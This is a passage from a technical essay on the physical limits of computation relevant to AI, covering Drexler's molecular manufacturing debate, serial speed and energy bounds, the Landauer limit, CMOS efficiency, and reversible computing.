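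Heat makes such an arm tremble. The typical size of the tremble is σ = √(k_B T / k_s), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and k_s the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature, k_B T is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. For an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is about 0.02 nm, less than a tenth of the distance between two silicon atoms. Heat alone therefore doesn't rule out the scheme if the parts are stiff. Drexler based his designs on diamond-like materials because they are stiff.

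Drexler calculated that each device could carry out more than a million operations a second with fewer than one error in 10¹⁵, and that a factory of such devices could make a kilogram of product in under three hours. His mechanical logic gate would occupy about 10 cubic nanometres, the volume of some 1,800 carbon atoms. A transistor in TSMC's N2 process takes up around 290,000 cubic nanometres, assuming its layer is 100 nm thick, so the gate would be almost 30,000 times smaller. Shrinking silicon transistors to a 15 nm pitch would make them ten times smaller.

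The claimed speed would require a huge number of devices. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so placing them all in three hours would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices, each placing a million atoms per second. Drexler proposes that the devices would build more devices, doubling their number in under three hours. At that rate, one device would become 5 × 10¹⁵ in about six days. Nobody has built such a device, and all of these figures come from calculation.

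### Drexler against Smalley

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. He attacked the idea in *Scientific American* in 2001, and the two men debated it in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003.

Smalley's first objection was that a machine's fingers would be too fat. A chemical reaction involves perhaps a dozen neighbouring atoms, and a machine that controlled each one would need more fingers than could fit. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His tools would hold one reactive molecule, whose own bonds would keep the other atoms in place. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, also work without fingers. Drexler was right about his own design. Stickiness remains a constraint,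 because the workpiece has to bind an atom more strongly than the tool does, but this only restricts the choice of tools.

Smalley then turned to the comparison with enzymes, arguing that enzymes work in water and that chemistry in water can't produce steel or a silicon chip. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water. Smalley overstated his case, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes also work in almost dry solvents, but his question was a good one. Drexler answered that his machines would work dry, using conveyors to move molecules instead of letting them drift. He cited the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells, as proof that a programmable molecular machine can do precise chemistry. The ribosome proves this only for soft chains of amino acids and is no evidence that a machine can build diamond.

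The deepest disagreement was about control. Smalley argued that pushing two molecules together along a few directions would rarely produce the intended reaction, because all the nearby atoms have to move in the right way. Drexler replied that, with well-chosen molecules, the standard theory of reaction rates predicts reliable reactions a million times a second. Neither had experiments that could settle the question. The answer may differ between reactions, and Drexler's scheme needs only enough working reactions to build useful things.

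The US National Research Council reviewed the question in its 2006 report *A Matter of Size*. It did not call the idea impossible, but it found that nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates and efficiency such systems might reach, or which line of research would lead to them. It recommended funding work that could link the theory to experimental demonstrations.

### What laboratories can do

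Since then, several techniques have placed atoms or molecules precisely, though none of them combines speed, accuracy and a free choice of material.

The most direct tool is the scanning probe, a needle with a tip fine enough to sense and move single atoms. In 1989 IBM researchers used one to spell "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms. In 2016 Kalff and colleagues in Delft stored a kilobyte of data by moving gaps around in a layer of chlorine atoms. They fitted about 0.8 bits per square nanometre, some 20,000 times the density of memory in TSMC's N2. So a bit can come close to the size of an atom, at least when it has no wires and a probe reads it. But the memory had to stay at −196 °C, and writing eight bytes took roughly ten minutes, so one probe would need about 2,400 years to write a gigabyte.

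Probes can also position atoms inside silicon. The tip clears a few sites on a surface covered with hydrogen, and phosphorus atoms from a gas settle there. In 2012, an Australian team used this method to make a working transistor around a single phosphorus atom. *An 11-qubit atom processor in silicon* (Edlbauer et al., 2025) describes a small quantum computer based on nine such atoms. The method places atoms precisely, but an atom doesn't always arrive. In 2021, Ivie and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories found that a site prepared for a single atom received one only about 63% of the time, though their model suggested that better conditions could raise this to nearly 100%.

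These experiments rely partly on gases or electric currents to do the chemistry. Mechanosynthesis in Drexler's sense has made less progress. In 2003, Oyabu and colleagues in Japan removed single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back, using mechanical force alone. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), Barrera and colleagues fixed specially designed molecules to a surface and brought a silicon probe up to them. The molecules repeatedly pulled single hydrogen atoms off the probe. Drexler's scheme needs reactions of this type, and the result counts against Smalley's view that positioning can't control chemistry. But it is only one reaction, and it removes an atom without building anything.

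Letting molecules assemble themselves is much faster. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, some 200 short strands of DNA fold a long one into a planned shape about 100 nm across. A test tube yields billions of copies within hours, but some of the short strands are missing. In 2018, Strauss and colleagues examined individual copies and found 95% of the short strands in place at the centre of the shape but only 48% at its edges.

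Proteins are more precise. A bacterial ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second and gets roughly one in several thousand wrong. People can now design new proteins for ribosomes to make. In *Computational design of serine hydrolases*, Lauko and colleagues (2025) used AI to design enzymes that split a particular chemical bond. The ones they examined matched the planned structure to within about 0.1 nm.

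An error rate low enough for making proteins would be too high for making large machine parts. At one error per 10,000 steps, a protein of 300 amino acids has no errors 97% of the time. A part made in a million steps would have about a hundred errors, and its chance of having none would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or practically zero. Even at one error per million steps, only 37% of such parts would be perfect. A manufacturer would have to come much closer to Drexler's one in 10¹⁵, find and repair mistakes, or design parts that still work with some atoms missing.

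### Would more design effort be enough?

Designed proteins are the best evidence that progress can be limited by a lack of design effort. For decades, biologists could make almost any protein they could specify, because cells supply the machinery, but they couldn't work out which sequence of amino acids would fold into the shape they wanted. AI trained on laboratory measurements largely solved that problem, and new enzymes followed within a few years. Fast testing helped, since a designer can order the DNA for a new protein and test it within weeks.

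Machines made of diamond have the opposite problem. Designs for them have existed since 1992, but nobody has built one. In *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2008), Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle used quantum chemistry to calculate 65 reaction sequences for building diamond with nine kinds of tool tip, along with 354 side reactions that could spoil them. Laboratories have tried almost none of these sequences. Even with more designs, someone would still have to make the tips, confirm that each reaction works, and build a first device with probes that place atoms one at a time.

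The slow progress is only weak evidence that the goal is impossible, because few laboratories have tried. A large AI workforce could calculate many more reactions and discard the hopeless ones before anyone tested them. It could also operate the microscopes. In 2022 researchers at Aalto University in Finland trained an AI program to move silver atoms with a probe, and it assembled a pattern of 42 atoms without help. Calculation and automation might considerably reduce the number of failed experiments, but each reaction would still have to work on a real surface.

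In 1981, Drexler proposed a route that suits AI better. It starts with designing proteins that work as simple machines, then uses them to build sturdier ones, moving step by step towards stiff materials. AI can already help with the first stage, and cells show that such molecular machines are possible, but nobody has shown that the later stages would work. If they can't, devices may never shrink below about a tenth of the area of today's transistors, and further gains would come mainly from stacking.

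## How fast computers can run

A processor's circuits carry out one small step with each pulse of a clock, an electrical signal that pulses billions of times a second. Clock rates rose several hundredfold between the early 1980s and the early 2000s, from a few million cycles a second to more than three billion (3 gigahertz, or GHz), then almost stopped rising. Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling, according to Markov's *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014). Industry forecasters had expected 10 GHz from the 45 nm generation of chips, which arrived around 2008 and ran at 3 to 4 GHz. Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2024 reached 6.2 GHz, but only in short bursts.

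Heat limits how fast a chip's clock can run. The power that a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to V²f, where V is the supply voltage and f the clock rate. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage as well, so power can rise with the cube of the clock rate. Conversely, a processor that runs at half the clock rate on half the voltage uses an eighth of the power, so two of them do as many steps as the original for a quarter of the power. Real chips save less, because transistors become unreliable if the voltage falls too far. But the saving was large enough that manufacturers began to put several processors on each chip instead of making one processor faster. AI chips take this approach furthest, with thousands of arithmetic units working at once at only about 2 GHz.

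### Serial speed and throughput

Throughput is the total number of steps a computer carries out per second. Serial speed is how fast it finishes a chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. Since the mid-2000s, throughput has grown enormously, while serial speed has grown little.

Simulating a molecule shows the difference between running one computation faster and running more computations at once. The program advances in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), because longer steps would miss the vibration of the chemical bonds. Simulating a microsecond of motion therefore takes about a billion steps. At a microsecond per step, a computer would finish in 17 minutes, but it would need 32 years to simulate a full second. A million such computers working separately could simulate a microsecond of motion for a million different molecules in the same 17 minutes, but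 they would still need 32 years to simulate a full second for any one of them.

An AI doing research needs throughput to compare a million candidate materials, and serial speed to work through a long argument or to choose each simulation based on the results of the last. By Amdahl's law, if 5% of a computation has to run in order, adding processors can't make the whole computation more than twenty times faster.

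### Neurons and clock cycles

A 2 GHz chip runs ten million times faster than a neuron that fires 200 times a second, but an AI on this chip wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster than a person.

The speed at which a computer could simulate a brain depends on its throughput as well as its clock speed, partly because the brain's neurons all work at the same time. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons fired 200 times a second and passed every signal on to a thousand others, the brain would carry about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ signals a second. A computer that handled 10¹⁶ signals a second would run this brain at a little over half its natural speed, however fast the computer's clock was. Most neurons fire far less often than this, so simulating a real brain might take less computing power.

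Language models face a similar problem, though they don't imitate individual neurons. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. To produce a token, the chip has to work through the model's layers in order and read the model's parameters from memory. If it has to read 100 gigabytes and its memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, each token takes at least 12.5 milliseconds, which limits the model to 80 tokens a second. A 2 GHz chip goes through at least 25 million cycles in that time.

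Engineers can shorten this time by splitting the model among several chips that read their parts at the same time. This works until the chips spend most of their time exchanging results. Engineers can also use each reading of the model to produce the next token for hundreds of users at once, which raises throughput but may make each user wait longer.

The research runs behind Chan and colleagues' estimate of an AI workforce give an idea of actual speeds. Their 500,000 tokens, spread over a full eight hours, come to 17 tokens a second, or roughly 13 words. That is about five times as fast as people talk, at two or three words a second. The comparison is crude, since people think many things they never put into words, and a token may represent more or less thought than a spoken word. Even so, a factor of five is far below both ten million and the 10,000-fold speed-up that Yudkowsky and Soares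 think hardware might permit.

### Energy and speed

Memory speed and the layout of today's models are engineering limits. The physical limit on speed comes from energy. In 1998, Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with little energy can't change quickly. To compute, a device has to pass from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from it, as when a bit changes from 0 to 1. If the system's average energy above its lowest possible level is E, this takes at least

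t = h/4E

where h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One joule therefore allows at most 4/h, or about 6 × 10³³, operations a second.

The proof, which *Spacetime foam* (2008) reproduces, is short. In quantum mechanics, a system's state can combine several energy levels Eₙ, with weights pₙ that add up to 1. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is

S = Σ pₙ exp(−2πiEₙt/h)

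A measurement can reliably tell the two states apart when S = 0. For any x that isn't negative, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x = 2πEₙt/h and averaging over the levels gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

When S is zero, its real part (Re S) and imaginary part (Im S) are both zero. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t is at least h/(4E). Physically, each energy level oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy, and the state changes as the levels drift out of step, which happens slowly when there is little energy.

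Few systems run exactly at this bound. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies all that do, and none of them has randomness that extends to all its possible states, as the randomness of ordinary heat does. But Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, point out that a quantum computer's operations can reach the bound, provided E includes only the energy of the interaction that changes the bits.

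Ordinary transistors operate far below this bound. According to Reilly and Lloyd, a transistor of the 5 nm generation uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation. At the bound, that much energy could flip a bit 6 × 10¹⁷ times a second, 300 million times the clock rate of a 2 GHz chip. They attribute the gap to the millions of electrons that each logic gate has to move. That number looks too high, since their figure for a transistor's capacitance implies only about 600 electrons at one volt. Even 600 is far more than a quantum computer needs, though, because it can store a bit in a single particle.

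Putting more energy into each switch to speed it up would eventually destroy it. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, notes that above about 10¹⁵ changes a second, the energy involved exceeds that of the chemical bonds in a molecule. The serial speed of a computer made of ordinary matter could therefore be at most about 500,000 times that of a 2 GHz chip. Reaching that limit would depend on whether engineers could find switches that fast and connect them.

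### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

The most famous calculation of a computer's maximum speed ignores chemical bonds altogether. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, considered one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre, and assumed that all of its mass was available as energy for computing. Einstein's formula gives

E = mc² = 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules

Multiplying the energy of Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" by 4/h gives a maximum speed of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Reilly and Lloyd put the combined speed of all the world's electronic computers at about 10²¹ operations a second. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too low, the laptop would be more than 27 orders of magnitude faster.

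In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann reached a similar figure by a different argument. Bremermann's limit is mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's number. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the quantum relation between energy and time he relied on. The Margolus–Levitin bound has a firmer foundation, but Bremermann's name still often appears in lists of physical limits, including the one Genewein and colleagues give for superintelligent AI.

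Lloyd's own description of the laptop shows why it is a poor engineering target. To use its full memory, it would have to turn all its matter into radiation at about 600 million degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Engineers would have to contain that radiation and control it through every step of a program. The machine would also make errors, and removing them produces heat. Even with one error in ten billion operations, a litre of hot plasma would have to take in and give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the Sun's power output. Lloyd concludes that such a computer would have to run below the maximum speed.

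He also works out a version that remains ordinary solid matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, the computer would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second, ten orders of magnitude fewer than the laptop. Small quantum computers already store bits in single nuclei, but controlling 10²⁵ of them would be much harder. Getting the results out would also be difficult. Reading just 10²³ bits through a single connection at a trillion bits a second would take more than 3,000 years.

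Gravity may lower the maximum speed further. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives a maximum for the laptop that is about a thousandth of Lloyd's for parallel work and about a billionth for serial work. The same argument lowers the solid computer's maximum only from 10⁴⁰ to 10³⁹. The limits for more extreme machines depend more heavily on untested physics.

### Which limits bind first

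These energy bounds don't explain why clock rates stopped at a few gigahertz, because in practice heat and the wires that connect transistors limit computers first. Markov concludes that bounds on energy and time are too loose to constrain practical computers. By his account, limits of the kind Lloyd derived would let Moore's law continue for 150 years or more, while in 2014 the industry forecast only another 10 to 20 years. He finds the theoretical limits on space and time much tighter.

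The speed of light limits how far a signal can travel in one clock cycle. At 5 GHz, light travels 6 cm per cycle. Signals in a chip's wires are much slower, and Markov notes that one cycle is far too short for them to cross the whole chip. Since about 2000, most of the delay has come from the wires rather than the logic gates, and the wires have become slower relative to the gates with each generation. In high-performance chips at the time Markov wrote, 50 to 80% of the gates were repeaters, which only pass signals along. Faster transistors therefore do little to speed up a chip whose delay comes mostly from its wires.

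Distance also limits how much parallel work can speed up a computation. Markov highlights a 1988 result by David Fisher. If processors sit on a flat grid and a signal moves one place per step, then after t steps the answer can depend only on the roughly t² processors within t places of the output. Each has done at most t operations, so the total is at most about t³. An answer that depends on T operations therefore takes at least about T^(1/3) steps. In a solid block of processors, the number within reach grows as t³, the total becomes t⁴, and the minimum falls to about T^(1/4).

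A trillion operations take at least about 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a solid block. More processors don't help, because their results would arrive too late. Markov calls the gain from the third dimension significant but not dramatic, and a chip would need as many layers as the problem requires to get all of it. Two or three layers, as in the stacked chips of 2014, don't change how the minimum number of steps grows with the size of the problem.

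### Larger computers and slower coordination

Making a computer smaller reduces the delay but also leaves less room for memory. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found an upper bound on the information that a region of radius R and energy E can hold:

I ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

Here ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. If all the energy is mass, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per kilogram of mass per metre of radius. A one-kilogram sphere with a volume of one litre could hold at most 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. This bound is very loose, like the energy bounds on speed. Lloyd estimates his laptop's memory at only 2 × 10³¹ bits, and a solid computer with one bit per nucleus would hold about 10²⁵. More memory than a small machine can hold requires a larger machine, which has longer delays.

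Sandberg measures the cost of size by the number of cycles that a signal needs to cross a system:

S = length / (signal speed × cycle time)

Signals in the human brain travel about 0.1 metres at about 100 metres a second, and Sandberg takes a neuron's cycle to be one millisecond, so S is about 1. The table shows Sandberg's figures for the brain and two imaginary computers, along with figures for two present-day systems, calculated in the same way with signals travelling at the speed of light.

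| System | Size | Cycle time | Cycles to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10 cm | 1 millisecond | about 1 |
| 5 GHz chip | 3 cm | 200 picoseconds | 0.5 |
| Data centre with 2 GHz chips | 300 m | 500 picoseconds | 2,000 |
| Planet-sized computer | 18,000 km | 1 picosecond | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Swarm of computers around the Sun, at the Earth's distance | 300 million km | 1 picosecond | 7 × 10¹⁴ |

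Sandberg's planet-sized computer could perform up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second, but its parts would switch so fast that only those within about 0.3 mm of one another could exchange signals in one cycle. In the swarm around the Sun, a message between distant parts would take 11 minutes on average. Each part could do an enormous amount of work while it waited, but a decision that needed all of them would take minutes or longer.

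The same reasoning limits the size of a fast mind. A human mind takes a tenth of a second or more to act as a whole, and light travels 30,000 km in a tenth of a second. Sandberg concludes that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be that large before delays slowed it down. The maximum size shrinks as the mind speeds up, to 3 km at 10,000 times human speed, which leaves room for a large data centre. At a million times human speed it is 30 metres, so the computer and all the heat it gives off would have to fit into one building.

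Larger minds could still work quickly if their parts rarely had to wait for one another. Sandberg points out that the brain does this to some extent, since fast local circuits handle much of perception and movement, and slower processes are used only when needed. An AI spread over several continents could likewise have each data centre work on its own problem and exchange results a few times a second. For a problem that can't be divided this way, the AI would be no faster than the largest group of chips that can stay synchronized.

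## How little energy a computation can use

Heat stopped clock rates from rising, and a computer's heat depends on how much energy each step uses. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, which today's computers do at almost every step, but none for calculation itself.

### The Landauer limit

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0, whatever it was before. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that this must give off heat.

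A memory made of one gas molecule in a box shows why. The bit is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half, and a partition keeps the molecule on its side. To erase the bit without knowing its value, remove the partition and slowly push in a piston from the right until only the left half remains. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, with an average pressure of k_B T/V, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and V the volume. Pushing against that pressure while the volume halves takes

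W = ∫ (k_B T/V) dV = k_B T ln 2

The temperature stays the same, so the molecule has no more energy than before, and all the work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), that heat is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Other kinds of memory have the same minimum. Erasure turns two equally likely states into one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k_B ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much entropy. A colder computer could erase bits with less energy, but on Earth it would need a refrigerator, and even a perfect refrigerator would use exactly as much energy as the computer saved.

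Experimenters first reached the limit about fifty years later. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes how they used lasers to hold a tiny bead in one of two positions, then measured the heat released when they erased this bit by forcing the bead into one position. The average heat fell to the Landauer limit only when they erased the bit slowly. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong, Lambson and Dhuey, 2014) reports a test on magnetic bits, which are closer to a practical memory. The result agreed with the limit to within two standard deviations.

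Some experiments have erased bits using less than k_B T ln 2 (about 0.69 k_B T) of energy. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes one that used between 0.13 and 0.49 k_B T but erased the bit only partially. In another, the particle storing the bit had more room in one of its two positions, so moving it there took less compression. Neither experiment breaks the second law, because a full erasure between two equal states still requires k_B T ln 2.

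### From erasures to arithmetic

Applying the limit on erasures to AI chips requires converting it into a limit on arithmetic, which is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single step, such as multiplying two numbers. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, makes the conversion for 8-bit numbers. An operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases 8 bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate results and rounds to 10 erasures per operation. Dividing the limit of 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule by 10 gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so efficiency could improve by a factor of about 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

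The figure of 10 is the weak point. Ordinary logic gates, the small circuits that combine bits, overwrite their old output whenever they produce a new one, so intermediate results count too. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a multiplier for 4-bit whole numbers with 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. Each full adder contains five gates and each half adder two, so the multiplier has 64 gates. The same design for 8-bit numbers has 320.

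Some gate outputs are predictable, so not every gate erases a full bit each time, and 8-bit floating-point numbers need a smaller multiplier than 8-bit whole numbers. But the circuits that control the multiplier also erase bits. A hundred erasures per operation is therefore more realistic for ordinary gates, and a thousand is plausible. The possible improvement falls to a factor of 300,000 (5.5 orders of magnitude) with 100 erasures and to 30,000 (4.5 orders) with 1,000.

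A circuit could get back to about 10 erasures by undoing its intermediate results instead of overwriting them, which is called reversible computing. Forethought treats reversible computing as a way to go beyond its estimate, but in practice the estimate already assumes some of it.

The figure for today's chips is also uncertain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives about 2 × 10¹³ 8-bit operations per joule for Nvidia's B200 chip. This is the manufacturer's peak rate, and it counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. For real workloads, in which chips wait for data and need cooling, Sharma assumes 10¹². Engineers could close some of this twentyfold gap without changing the transistors.

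### The price of reliability and speed

A computer that used only the Landauer minimum would be useless, because heat would flip its bits at random. A transistor keeps its state behind an energy barrier, and random heat motion can carry it over the barrier into the other state. The chance of this at any moment is roughly exp(−E/k_B T), where E is the height of the barrier. If E equals the Landauer minimum, k_B T ln 2, the chance is one half.

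Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, so heat has about 1.5 × 10²⁰ chances a second to flip a bit. Keeping errors to one a year requires an energy barrier of about 64 k_B T, or 92 times the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues likewise allow a factor of 10 to 100 for reliability. If an operation erases 100 bits and each erasure uses 100 times the minimum energy, the room for improvement shrinks to a factor of 3,000.

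Tolerating errors in the erasure itself saves little energy. By the entropy formula, letting one erasure in a hundred fail lowers the minimum heat by only 8%. *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016) examines this trade-off between heat and errors.

Erasing a bit faster also takes more energy. In slow erasures, the heat above the Landauer limit is roughly inversely proportional to the time taken, so halving the time roughly doubles the excess. The bead in the Lyon experiment needed tens of seconds to get close to the limit. Smaller, faster-responding memories can get close much sooner, but a processor's cycle lasts half a nanosecond.

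Actual transistors still use far more energy than even the reliable minimum. Reilly and Lloyd give 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation for a recent transistor, which is about 35,000 times the Landauer limit. A chip with 10¹³ FLOP per joule uses 10⁻¹³ joules for one arithmetic step, as much as about a thousand of these transistor operations.

### The limit for silicon

Ho and colleagues estimate how much of this room is open to CMOS, the standard type of silicon circuit. They add up the energy for switching transistors and the energy for charging the wires between them:

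E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Here Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of switches per operation. Each switch charges at least one wire of length L, with a capacitance of C per metre, to a voltage V.

The researchers give each quantity a range. A switch might use between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. A 4-bit operation might need 30 switches if only a tenth of the multiplier's transistors change state, or 3,000 counting all the control circuits. The wire per switch could shrink from about 240 nm today to between 12.5 and 190 nm, and the voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6. At the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation.

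Together, these values would allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. When Ho and colleagues drew random values from all the ranges, the typical result was about half as high, 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because a high value for either energy term dominates the sum. A 16-bit multiplier needs about 16 times as many gates as a 4-bit one, so the limit at 16 bits is about 2.9 × 10¹⁴. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement, though Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000.

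Voltage strongly affects the estimate because it is squared in the formula. Ho and colleagues cite other researchers who think practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, about twice the middle of the range. At that voltage, with everything else unchanged, the possible improvement would be closer to 80-fold.

The estimate also leaves out memory. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collect, fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules (5 × 10⁻¹² joules). Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, over a hundred times the energy of multiplying it on an H100. AI chips need fewer fetches because they use each number many times, but not every program allows that.

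Sandia (2023) is more pessimistic. The laboratory's slides for a talk on reversible computing put conventional CMOS only about ten times away from its ultimate limit. That figure refers to the energy of individual devices, so it leaves out savings from simpler circuits. It also comes from a talk making the case for a replacement for CMOS.

Ho and colleagues' figure is an engineering limit for chips that keep memory separate from logic, carry signals as electric charge, and discard the energy used in each switching operation. Optical connections or circuits that compute inside the memory could surpass this limit.

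### Comparison with the brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Sharma reports estimates that it performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, it would perform 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, which is 5 to 500 times Forethought's figure for today's chips.

The range is so wide because nobody knows which brain activity to count as computation. The low estimates count signals crossing synapses, the connections between neurons. Higher ones include what happens in a neuron's branches before it fires, and slower chemical changes. An estimate could also be lower than Sharma's. If 10¹⁴ synapses each pass on one signal a second, the brain handles 5 × 10¹² signals per joule, and chips already do more computation per joule than the brain.

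The silicon limit converts to about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per joule, which is within Sharma's range for the brain. Sandia's slides put the practical limit for 8-bit arithmetic near the energy the brain spends when a synapse fires. So conventional chips might eventually match the brain's efficiency without greatly exceeding it.

Brains show that very capable thinking can run on 20 watts, which no AI system of similar ability does today. This may be partly because a synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it, so the brain doesn't have to fetch it from a separate memory. Neurons are also slow, which saves energy. But the brain is not evidence that anything can approach 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, which is at least 6,000 times the highest estimate for the brain.

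### Getting the heat out

Energy use also limits how tightly engineers can pack working circuits. An H100 chip turns 700 watts into heat on 8.1 square centimetres of silicon, or 86 watts per square centimetre. If engineers stacked 73 such chips and all the heat left through the top, the top would have to shed as much heat per square centimetre as the Sun's surface does.

Water can carry away more heat than air. In 1981 David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease at Stanford removed 790 watts per square centimetre by pumping water through narrow channels in silicon, enough to cool a stack of about nine H100s. Running channels between the layers would allow taller stacks, but the channels take up room and lengthen the wires between layers.

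Stacking, which offers the most room for denser chips, therefore depends on energy efficiency. If each operation used a hundredth of the energy, a hundred layers would give off as much heat as one does now. Without that saving, a tall stack has to run slowly or leave most of its circuits switched off at any moment.

Cooling is already a major expense. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), less than half the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips, and a significant share of the rest goes to cooling. The total energy available to AI is a separate limit, which depends on building power stations and solar panels.

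### Computing without erasing

To go below the Landauer limit, a computer has to avoid erasing information. An AND gate erases information. It outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two. Applying the gate a second time restores the original inputs. Engineers can make any logic circuit out of such gates.

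However, a long calculation fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would use as much energy as before. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed how to avoid this. The computer runs the calculation, keeping every intermediate result, and copies the answer into blank memory. It then runs the calculation backwards, which turns the intermediate results back into blank memory and leaves only the input and the answer. Erasing the answer later takes k_B T ln 2 of energy per bit, however long the calculation was.

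Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) point out in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that blank memory is itself a resource, because someone had to prepare it. A computer that kept writing to fresh memory could seem to beat the Landauer limit only because the accounting left out that preparation.

Bennett's method needs enough memory for the whole history of a calculation. In 1989 he published a way to use less memory by taking more time. The computer works out the first half of the calculation, saves its state, works out the second half, and then runs the first half again in reverse to clear the saved state. It divides each half in the same way, and so on. With n levels of halving, a calculation of 2ⁿ stages takes 3ⁿ stages of work but only about n saved states. For 1,024 stages, the computer does 58 times as much work but stores about 10 states instead of 1,024. Other versions of the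 method take less time but need more memory.

The hardware pays for reversibility in speed. When an ordinary chip charges a wire, it connects the wire to a fixed voltage, and half of the energy supplied, CV²/2, turns into heat whatever the wire's resistance R. (C is now the capacitance of the whole wire.) If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, much longer than RC, the loss is only about

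E = (RC/t) × CV²

When t is 20 times RC, the loss is a tenth of the usual amount. The circuit can then return the energy stored in the wire to the power supply just as gradually. Experiments support the principle. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reviews a test in which moving charge through a resistor without erasing information gave off much less heat than k_B T ln 2.

According to the formula, a circuit that runs a thousand times slower loses a thousandth of the energy per operation, but engineers then need a thousand such circuits to do the same work in the same time. Real transistors also leak current all the time, so beyond some point a slower circuit wastes more energy per operation.

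Slowing computation to save energy makes little sense at present prices. Ho and colleagues put the cost of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. Halving the energy by halving the speed would save $1,500 of electricity for the same work, but would require a second $30,000 chip. Reversible computing becomes attractive if chips get much cheaper or if heat prevents packing them closer together.

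The most advanced prototype comes from Vaire, a British start-up. Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* in May that the company expected its components to halve the electricity for many computations, though nobody had independently verified this. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test, Vaire's first chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives company figures consistent with this, with savings of 29% for an adding circuit and 44% for a simple array of capacitors. The chip handled data at 500 MHz, about a quarter of the rate of an AI chip.

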